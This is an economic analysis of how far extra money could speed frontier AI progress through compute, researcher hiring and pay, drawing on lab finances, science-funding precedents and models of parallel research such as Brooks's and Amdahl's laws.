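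Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, because each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. At the 2025 pace, a single lab would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Part of the delay comes from investors waiting to see whether one stage earns anything before paying for the next. Unlimited funding would remove that wait, but construction would still take time.

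### An estimate for a national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, tried to estimate what a government could achieve with maximum spending. They imagined that the United States pooled its private companies' AI compute and invested the same share of national income as it gave NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. That share was 0.8%, twice the peak for the original Manhattan Project, and would come to about $244 billion a year.

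Suppose the project spends this for three years, with 80% going to hardware. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and each year after that it buys 1.3 times as much as the year before. The three years' purchases together have a speed of:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second

This is about as fast as 17 million H100s. The project then uses all its chips for one training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume they reach 40% of their top speed. They also assume that the run uses shorter numbers, which doubles the speed:

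1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers and added the chips already installed. They arrived at 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough, they estimated, for a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Under the speed assumptions of the first calculation, 27 million H100s would provide only about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, close to their headline result of 2 × 10^29. A run of that size would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI had earlier found that companies growing their training runs fourfold a year could reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, so the project would be about two years ahead.

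Much of the lead comes from pooling existing resources under one organisation. Berg and Ho found that $244 billion a year was roughly what American buyers were going to spend on AI hardware anyway. Pooling would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, which is about a year of growth at the usual rate.

Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City's average consumption, and that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But they multiply each chip's power draw by the same 40% that they use for its speed, and a chip running at 40% of its top speed still draws much more than 40% of its maximum power. Without that factor, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts. In January 2026, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents already required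 more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At the same efficiency, 27 million would require at least 18. Newer chips would need less, but probably not 60% less. A project that could not find that much power in one place would have to split the run between sites.

Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out two other difficulties. First, a buyer of this size would drive up prices, but their calculation assumes that compute gets cheaper every year, and they made it before memory prices rose. Second, small tests can mislead, so a lab cannot safely go from today's runs to one 500 times larger. It has to try intermediate sizes in turn, and each trial takes time no matter how many chips are available. They cite GPT-4.5, which took OpenAI longer and needed far more work than expected.

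Since then, private companies have outspent the imagined project. KB Securities' figures imply that the largest cloud companies are investing about $800 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than three times the project's $244 billion. Chip manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and were selling about 4.5 million a quarter, going by the market shares in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute. Even if sales had stopped growing, those five would own about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected for the whole country.

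The projected training run is still far off. By mid-2026, the largest known run was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The projected run is 400 times larger. The largest data centre held about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If that record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 4 million by the end of 2027, less than a sixth of what the run would need. Labs do not appear to have used even their existing capacity in full. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 700,000 H100s could complete a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. The chips exist, but they are spread across many sites, belong to competing companies and are used much of the time to serve customers or run experiments. A national project could change who controls them, but it is much less clear that the people in charge would want to use them all for one run.

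### A lab with cash to spare

Anthropic's recent accounts show a lab with more money than it can immediately turn into compute. The company published its S-1, the filing required of American companies before they sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. By the end of June it had raised a total of $141.1 billion, a figure thezvi quotes from the filing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

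Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Its savings would have covered spending at that rate for more than seven years. Yet the company told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

The reason is largely timing. Because orders are placed 12 to 18 months ahead, Anthropic ordered most of the compute it used in early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, a fourteenth of its revenue in the same period a year later. Ordering cautiously was not unreasonable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that a company which buys for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth goes bankrupt. A lab guaranteed unlimited funds could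 have ordered far more in 2024, but the same money arriving in 2026 came too late for those orders.

Anthropic could still partly avoid the queue by paying more. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at a significantly higher price than under long contracts, and its total compute bill rose to $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Between May and October it also agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion in a series of deals, with full delivery expected in December. Once all the chips are delivered, they will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the third quarter. Anthropic now uses several sites, including Colossus, which xAI had built to train its own models. It gained capacity in months that would have taken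 years to build, and most of that capacity was no longer available to a rival lab.

At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The leading labs' share has been growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the supply of new chips. A lab with an unlimited budget could increase its share further, until the owners of the remaining chips refused to sell or governments intervened.

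Anthropic's long-term spending commitments total $895.4 billion in the amended filing, almost all for computing, equipment and data centres, and $900.9 billion in a later version, according to Mint (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030. The total is nearly seven times the company's cash, so Anthropic has ample money for this year's chip deliveries but depends on continued growth to pay for those of the next decade.

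None of this proves that a shortage of compute held back Anthropic's research. "Compute-constrained" refers to customer demand that exceeded what the company could serve. Investors were also deciding whether nearly $900 billion of commitments made sense, and a shortage helps justify them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, and only $2.38 billion to serving paying customers.

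These figures put an upper limit on how much serving customers could have slowed research. If Anthropic had stopped serving paying customers, it would have lost $16.3 billion in revenue and its researchers would have had about 40% more compute. With Redwood Research's preferred exponent of 0.45 for compute, that would have made algorithmic research about 16% faster. The research teams may well have been able to use several times as much compute as they had, and Tom Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, calls it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". Brown is better placed to judge this than anyone outside the company, but obtaining compute is also his job, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips between research and customers.

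### How much progress more compute buys

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links compute to a measure of AI capability from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is how long skilled people need for the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months.

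In their model, task length depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency follows the standard research equation, but with experiment compute as the only input. Researchers drop out, on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. After a period of adjustment, algorithmic efficiency then grows at r times the rate of experiment compute, where r is the return to research. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate:

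growth of task length = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage rise in task length from 1% more training compute with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for r. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. When they include researchers in the equation and let staff numbers keep growing as before, the growth rate of task length falls by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving researchers out hardly affects the result.

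A test of whether ε is constant used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well (an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how much data each model saw), though the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. The test covers only the direct effect of a larger training run. It is only an assumption that more compute for experiments also brings proportionally better methods, and past trends cannot confirm it because staff, money and compute all grew together.

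The two constants also imply that a one-off tenfold increase in compute for both training and experiments eventually makes the tasks models can complete about 7.7 times longer. At a doubling time of seven months, this equals about 21 months of progress. If researchers account for two thirds of research effort, the share Whitfill and colleagues use in their check on staff, the same increase without extra staff yields only about 14 months. To permanently double the growth rate of task length, a lab whose compute triples every year would have to multiply it by nine every year. After three years it would need 27 times as much compute as on its old path, and a supply chain growing 2.5-fold a year could not meet that demand for long.

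Whitfill and colleagues focused on the opposite case. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they estimated that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay in reaching an 80% success rate was seven years.

The model does not fit what happened in 2026. METR reported in November that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice the old pace, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. OpenAI's compute and task lengths grew at nearly the same rate over the period that Whitfill and colleagues studied, so by their formula compute should now be growing about tenfold a year. But even allowing for cheaper chips, Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending buys at most five- or sixfold growth in compute, and OpenAI's spending growth buys less. The world's supply of new chips has stayed on its 2.5-fold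 trend.

Better use of the same hardware explains some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. That helps a lab that uses many agents in its own research, but it does not by itself make a newly trained model better. A likelier main cause is that AI systems now do part of the research. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to this, but Whitfill and colleagues rule it out by assumption. They state that their model holds only while compute, and not labour of any kind, limits the discovery of better methods. If AI labour did cause the speed-up in 2026, then labour was limiting progress more than the model allows, and a lab that bought chips only for larger experiments and training runs would have missed part of the gain.

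## Turning money into researchers

A lab that has ordered every chip it can get may still have money left to spend on researchers. Most of the people it wants already have good jobs, so it has to offer more than they earn now. When few people have the right skills, a larger budget raises pay more than it raises the number of people doing research.

How the money divides depends on the elasticity of labour supply, ε, which is the percentage rise in the number of workers when pay rises by 1%. If ε is constant, headcount is proportional to pay^ε. The budget is pay times headcount, or pay^(1 + ε), so:

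headcount grows as budget^(ε/(1 + ε)), and pay grows as budget^(1/(1 + ε))

| ε | People, with 10 times the budget | Pay, with 10 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2.15 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.6 times | 2.15 times |
| 10 | 8.1 times | 1.2 times |

A single lab faces a high ε because it can hire from its rivals. The field as a whole has to find people who don't yet do this work, so its ε is lower, especially in the first few years.

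A larger staff budget speeds up research only to the extent that it adds researchers. With Redwood Research's preferred exponent of 0.55 on labour, ten times the staff budget makes algorithmic research about 1.5 times as fast if ε, the wage elasticity of researcher supply, is 0.5, and 2.3 times as fast if ε is 2. Neither figure includes the parallelisation penalty.

### What science budgets bought

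Governments faced this problem decades before AI labs did. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, pointed out that spending an extra 1% of American national income on research would come to $100 billion a year. At $200,000 to hire and equip each person, using it all would require about 500,000 more researchers. If there weren't that many to hire, employers could only bid up the pay of existing researchers.

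Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect by comparing survey data on the pay of American scientists and engineers with federal research spending. During the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, that spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that the data covered 1968 to 1994 and that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but not mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general rise in technical workers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

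These numbers allow a rough guess at ε. If the total wage bill for physicists also rose by 11%, a 6.2% rise in pay implies about 4.5% more physicists, which makes ε about 0.7. At that value, ten times the budget would pay for about 2.6 times as many people. The true ε could be lower, because the government paid only part of the physicists' wages, so the total may have risen by less than 11%.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30% to 50% too high. The subsidies also raised wages for employers without government money, who could then afford less research of their own. A lab with unlimited funds would affect poorer labs and universities in the same way.

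Higher pay should eventually draw more people into a field, but Romer found that American universities responded slowly. From 1986 to 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded annually in the United States rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. Americans earned about 2,000 of the additional doctorates and foreigners 4,500. The number of undergraduate computer science degrees at the end of the period was about the same as in the early 1980s, despite the arrival of the personal computer and the internet. Romer blamed the universities, which had fixed numbers of teachers in each department and little reason to move posts to the sciences. Strict grading also kept science classes small. At 21 selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in comparable English courses. Romer therefore wanted the government to pay for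 more places and fellowships instead of subsidising employers' demand for scientists.

Later evidence is more favourable to spending. Research quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump* used data on industries in several rich countries and on individual French firms. To isolate the effect of government funding, it relied on changes in defence research, which governments decide on largely for military reasons. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, and the number of research jobs rose as well as pay. This contradicts Goolsbee less than it seems to, because one industry can hire researchers away from another. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140% to 210% on non-defence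 research. Those gains came in the long run, after people had time to train.

### A budget that doubled in five years

The closest precedent for a sudden, large increase in research money is the American government's doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its medical research agency. According to Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, the budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Over the same period, the number of senior full-time academics in the life sciences grew by 13%, and the number of postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorate, grew by 18%. Many of the new postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of those had trained outside the United States.

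Rising pay doesn't explain why funding grew faster than the number of researchers. Adjusted for consumer prices rather than biomedical research costs, funding rose 76%, so those costs, including pay, rose only about 6% faster than consumer prices. The number of the main research grants grew by about 19%, and the NIH also made the average grant larger. A funder can therefore spend much more without getting many more researchers, even when wages don't rise sharply.

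The extra money had no obvious effect on output. American labs published more biomedical papers each year, but the number had been growing steadily before the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them and found that a grant had only a small effect on publications. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, or whether it improved the papers' quality.

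The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 it had lost 10.9% of its purchasing power. Success rates for applications fell between 2003 and 2006, from 20.5% to 14.7% for first-time applicants and from 35.1% to 23.6% for experienced ones. Only 20% to 30% of the enlarged group of postdocs could expect an academic research job, compared with about three quarters in the 1970s.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the damage. A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double in five years by growing by 200 people a year, it must take in 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year to stay that size, so there are far fewer openings for the next graduates even though no budget has been cut.

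Fast growth also costs more. Labs have to recruit, move, equip and train everyone at once, and the costs tend to rise faster than the number of people hired. If they rise with the square of the number hired in a year, hiring 100 people in one year costs five times as much as hiring 20 a year for five years. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended steady increases for this reason in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology). A funder with unlimited money can ignore the cost and never has to stop spending, but it still needs experienced people to teach the new ones.

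### How many people can do the work

Estimates of the AI talent pool range from a few hundred people to many thousands, mostly because they cover different groups. The largest figures are for whole companies, including managers and operations staff. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. Anthropic had about 5,300 in September 2026.

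According to the data service People in AI, cited by 宁 (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. The typical Anthropic researcher had been there for only 0.8 years.

The smallest counts cover people who can lead the training of a large model. A recruiter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, said that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, listed a few hundred core researchers it wanted to hire in 2024. Calcalist writes of a few hundred elite researchers worldwide, but there are probably more if China alone has 200. None of these sources explains how it arrived at its number, and recruiters benefit when companies believe that talent is scarce.

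A doctorate in science or engineering takes four to eight years after a first degree, according to Romer. Doctoral students don't learn to run a training job on 10,000 chips, because universities don't have that many to spare. 36Kr reports that only a few large companies and top labs can offer that experience, and that few of their own employees ever direct such a run. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. The number of places to learn therefore depends on how many organisations have large amounts of compute. Buying chips for a new lab also gives people a place to learn, although training them takes years and requires somebody to teach them.

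Immigration is faster for a single country, but it moves people who may already be working on AI elsewhere. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, approved applications for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI (Drecksler, 2026). Nvidia's rose from 641 to 765, while Google's fell by 64% (Business Today, 2026). Some of these applications may have been for people who already lived in the United States. In June 2026, a judge struck down a $100,000 fee that the Trump administration had imposed on applicants from abroad. The fee would hardly have deterred these companies, since OpenAI's employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, fifteen times the fee.

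Ordinary engineers are easier to find. The Pragmatic Engineer lists the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks among the main sources of hires for both Anthropic and OpenAI. An engineer who leaves Stripe to keep a training cluster running adds to the number of people working on frontier AI. The supply of such engineers is probably quite elastic, though not unlimited. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, recruiters say that AI salaries have risen 35% to 45% in two years and that jobs which once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or more.

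### What Meta's money bought

Meta provides the best-known test of what very high pay can do. In April 2025, it had plenty of money and chips, but critics widely panned the Llama 4 models it released that month. In June, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then began recruiting for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Their offers to researchers at rival labs reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

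Press reports described signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but the exact sums are disputed. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that such offers were real and called them fairly cheap for the value such people create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. The headline figures also overstate what people could count on, because much of the pay was in shares. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* explains that employees typically had to meet performance targets and might wait more than four years to receive all their shares.

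Some people accepted the offers. Early in the campaign, Meta hired at least 16 researchers and engineers from other companies, including 10 from OpenAI, among them Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. By the end of the summer, it had hired more than 50 specialists, according to The American Bazaar. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, first turned down an offer that The Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". He joined a few months later for an undisclosed sum. He left in September 2026, less than a year after joining, reportedly for Anthropic (TNW, *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*).

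The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, after Meta spent nine months rebuilding its training methods. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Muse Spark* (2026), ranked it behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported that in July the next version still trailed rivals' flagship models on a coding leaderboard. That version scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, and its successors scored 57 in August and 61 in September. By then only Anthropic's best models were ahead, with a top score of 66, and Artificial Analysis judged in *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that Meta had reached the frontier.

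Meta, which was well behind, took about 15 months to catch up with most of its rivals. It says Muse Spark reached the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Algorithmic efficiency across the field roughly triples each year, so a gain of about a factor of three would have been normal for the year between the two models. The remaining factor of more than three is a plausible measure of what Meta gained by hiring people who knew better methods and letting them start again. The measure is rough because Meta chose the comparison itself and was also committing hundreds of billions of dollars to new computing infrastructure.

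Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year but lost 785, according to the People in AI data. Some of the losses may have been layoffs, since Meta cut 600 jobs at its older research lab (TNW, 2026). The money changed who worked at Meta, and knowledge of how to train a frontier model seems to have been scarcer there than chips or staff in general.

### Moving talent and adding to it

Meta's gains came partly at the expense of other labs. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion, but at least five of its founding members left for Meta, and several others also left. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion. Fortune (2026) describes both start-ups as unable to match the largest companies' pay. Raising a billion dollars does not ensure that a new lab can keep its staff if a richer company wants them.

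The same thing happens in China. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the large internet companies in a year, and that top pay reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model team, and about 30 of them joined its competitor Tencent. 36Kr reports that a few people on each model team earn more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

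Such moves can still speed up the field. A researcher who changes jobs brings lessons from the old team's failed experiments, which saves the new employer from repeating them, and the old team keeps those lessons too. 36Kr gives the example of Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 and helped ByteDance achieve a breakthrough in models that handle images and video. But spreading known methods mostly helps lagging labs catch up. It does less for the leading lab, which may lose months when key people leave mid-project.

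Competition for researchers adds to the total research effort only when it draws in people who would otherwise have done something else, or makes better use of those already in the field. There are signs that it is drawing people in. Doctoral students who work as interns in the core AI teams of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about $700 to $830. Two years ago the average was 10,000 yuan a month. Higher pay should persuade more students to choose AI, but most will need years to become useful. It also tempts some to leave university early. One intern, promised 3 million yuan a year on graduation, told 36Kr that he wanted to graduate at once.

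Better use of people is harder to measure. In 2025, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic also kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, against 67% at OpenAI. Pay may be part of the reason. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* reports that in visa filings from before Meta's campaign, base salaries for technical staff ran from $300,000 to $690,000 at Anthropic and from $200,000 to $530,000 at OpenAI. The filings covered only 14 people at Anthropic and 29 at OpenAI. The field gained from these moves if people made them because they could do better research at Anthropic, but it may have gained nothing if they moved for the money.

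### Staff costs and compute costs

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for that year implies a compute bill of about $4.5 billion for everything except final training runs. Salaries were therefore 41% of combined spending on salaries and compute using the first compute figure, or 13% using the second.

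These shares understate the role of people if researchers are hard to hire, and ε shows by how much. When a lab has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, that person really costs:

pay × (1 + 1/ε)

With ε at 2, this is one and a half times the new person's pay, and with ε at 0.5 it is three times. Multiplying the salary bill by the same factor corrects the estimate of labour's share in research:

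| Research compute in 2024 | Uncorrected share | Share if ε = 2 | Share if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (The Information) | 41% | 51% | 68% |
| $4.5 billion (Denain and Wu) | 13% | 19% | 32% |

The disagreement about compute matters as much as ε does. The salary figure also includes people who do no research and probably leaves out shares, which have become the larger part of pay. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) reports that base pay for OpenAI's research scientists ranged from $245,000 to $685,000 in early 2026. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, or about $6 billion in total, more than eight times the 2024 salary bill. If OpenAI's spending on research compute tripled in 2025, as its total compute spending roughly did, it reached about $13.5 billion, and shares alone made up about 30% of the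 combined cost of shares and research compute.

Companies can offer researchers shares, which cost the company no cash and which employees value because they might be worth far more later. A government project or a charity has no shares to give, so even with unlimited funding it would have to offer more cash than a company does, or attract people in some other way.

Large compute budgets also help explain the extreme offers. 宁 argues that companies price a researcher by what they would lose without one, such as the cost of a failed training run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research and internal work used compute at a rate of nearly $12 billion a year, so a person who made that compute 1% more productive would be worth almost $120 million a year. Pay for the few people who might do this can therefore keep rising as labs buy more chips, even if the number of such people doesn't change.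 宁 adds that the premium comes from working at the bottleneck, so researchers would lose it if the bottleneck moved, even if they stayed in the same job.

For the rest of the staff, pay is small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.9 million per employee. The company could afford to double everyone's pay, but if ε is 0.5 for the field, doubling pay across the industry would bring in only 41% more people.

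### Small and cheaper teams

DeepSeek is usually cited as evidence that a lab need not win this contest. The Chinese company reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million in chip time. That figure left out salaries and all earlier experiments, so the model cost far more in total. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr that year that his team consisted mostly of recent graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, with no famous recruits from abroad. He said the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and had never been money.

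If able graduates can learn to build a strong model within a few years, money can increase the supply of researchers more than the recruiters' lists suggest. A patient funder could then train people instead of bidding for the few hundred who already have experience. A result from Z.ai, another Chinese developer much smaller than Meta, supports this view. Its GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in September 2026, one point below the generally available version of Meta's Muse Spark.

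These cases are limited evidence because both companies could learn from methods that richer labs had already shown to work, which is easier than finding new ones. They also still have to compete for talent. Z.ai lost one of the main contributors to its GLM-4.5 model to Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, where he worked on coding skills, which had been Z.ai's strength. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each since raised a large sum from outside investors.

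## Why more people and more experiments do not speed work in proportion

A lab with ten times as many researchers and ten times as many chips for their experiments will probably not make progress ten times as fast. Some of the new people will repeat what colleagues are already doing, and everyone will spend more time keeping the others informed. Some steps will have to wait for earlier ones to finish, however many people are available. The standard model of research represents all these losses with an exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, ten times the researchers, with chips to match, make progress 3.2 times as fast. Each researcher then achieves about a third as much as before, a loss called the parallelisation penalty.

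### Duplicated work

A car maker that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many cars by doing everything twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, as Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If two teams write the same paper about a new algorithm, the second paper is worth almost nothing because everyone can already use the first.

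Suppose 100 ideas look equally promising and each researcher picks one at random. On average, ten researchers will test between nine and ten different ideas, 100 will test about 63, and 1,000 will test practically all of them. The first tenfold increase in staff multiplies the number of ideas tested by about 6.6, but the second multiplies it by only about 1.6.

Managers can prevent much of this duplication inside one lab by assigning ideas to researchers. Nobody does that for rival labs, which hide their results from each other. According to the research on patent races that Bulut and Moschini (2005) review in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, competing firms choose projects that are more similar than is best for society. A funder who split the money among ten labs would therefore probably pay for more duplication than one who gave it all to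 a single lab. *Academia x Industry* (2026) advises researchers not to build tools that other people will build anyway.

Some overlap between projects is worth paying for, but each additional attempt adds less. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model to help the US Air Force decide how many competing projects to run. The teams try different approaches, and the funder continues with the best. This makes most sense in the early, cheap stages of development and when the goal is a large technical advance. If the quality of the results follows a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 about 2.5, so the extra 90 attempts add only about one standard deviation.

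### Coordination and Brooks's law

In a group of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs may need to talk to each other. That is 45 pairs for 10 people and 4,950 for 100, so ten times the people make 110 times the pairs. If each pair needs half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours, ten people spend 4.5 hours each on these conversations and together have 355 hours left for research. Forty people have 820 hours left, which is only 2.3 times as much research time from four times the people. Beyond about 40 people, total research time falls, and it reaches zero at 81.

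Organisations reduce the number of pairs of people who need to communicate by splitting into teams. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs, but ten teams of ten, whose leaders also talk to each other, have 495. However, a researcher may then repeat work because she hasn't heard that another team already tried her idea.

Brooks (1975) gave the classic account of these problems in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about software development. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without needing to communicate, as in picking cotton. New programmers also need training, which takes up the time of experienced ones.

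Brooks gave an example in which adding programmers to a late project leaves it as late as if nobody had joined. Three people are supposed to finish a job in four months, or 12 person-months, but the work planned for the first month takes two. If the rest of the estimate was right, nine person-months of work remain, and a manager who wants to keep the deadline adds two people. One of the three experienced programmers spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of the planned work. Five people then have one month to do the remaining seven person-months of work. They also have to divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and requires more testing.

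This became Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called it an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies to projects close to their deadline. If the two newcomers had joined a year before the end, they would easily have made up for the month of training. A large hiring budget is therefore least useful to a lab that wants a better model within months.

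Small teams are too slow for very large projects. IBM's operating system OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. Brooks estimated that a team of ten would still have needed ten years, even if each member were seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and the reduced need for communication gave another sevenfold gain. A funder who cares about the date and not the cost should therefore choose the large team, despite the waste. Brooks recommended a compromise proposed by Harlan Mills, who compared it to a surgical team. One chief programmer designs and writes the program, while the others build tools, edit the documentation and handle the paperwork. This adds people without adding many who have to agree on the design.

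### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law limits the gain from more staff, as it limited Anthropic's gain from faster coding. Suppose 20% of a project's time goes to steps that must be done in order, and the staff can divide up the other 80%. With ten times the staff, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even with unlimited staff, the sequential steps still take 0.2 of the original time, so the project can never go more than 5 times faster.

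A constant λ has no such ceiling. The table shows how many times faster the work goes under each assumption.

| Staff | 20% of the work is serial | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 4.98 | 32 | 126 |

A serial share of 20% and a λ of 0.5 give nearly the same speedup for a tenfold increase but very different speedups for much larger increases, so a λ estimated from ordinary teams may be a poor guide to gigantic ones.

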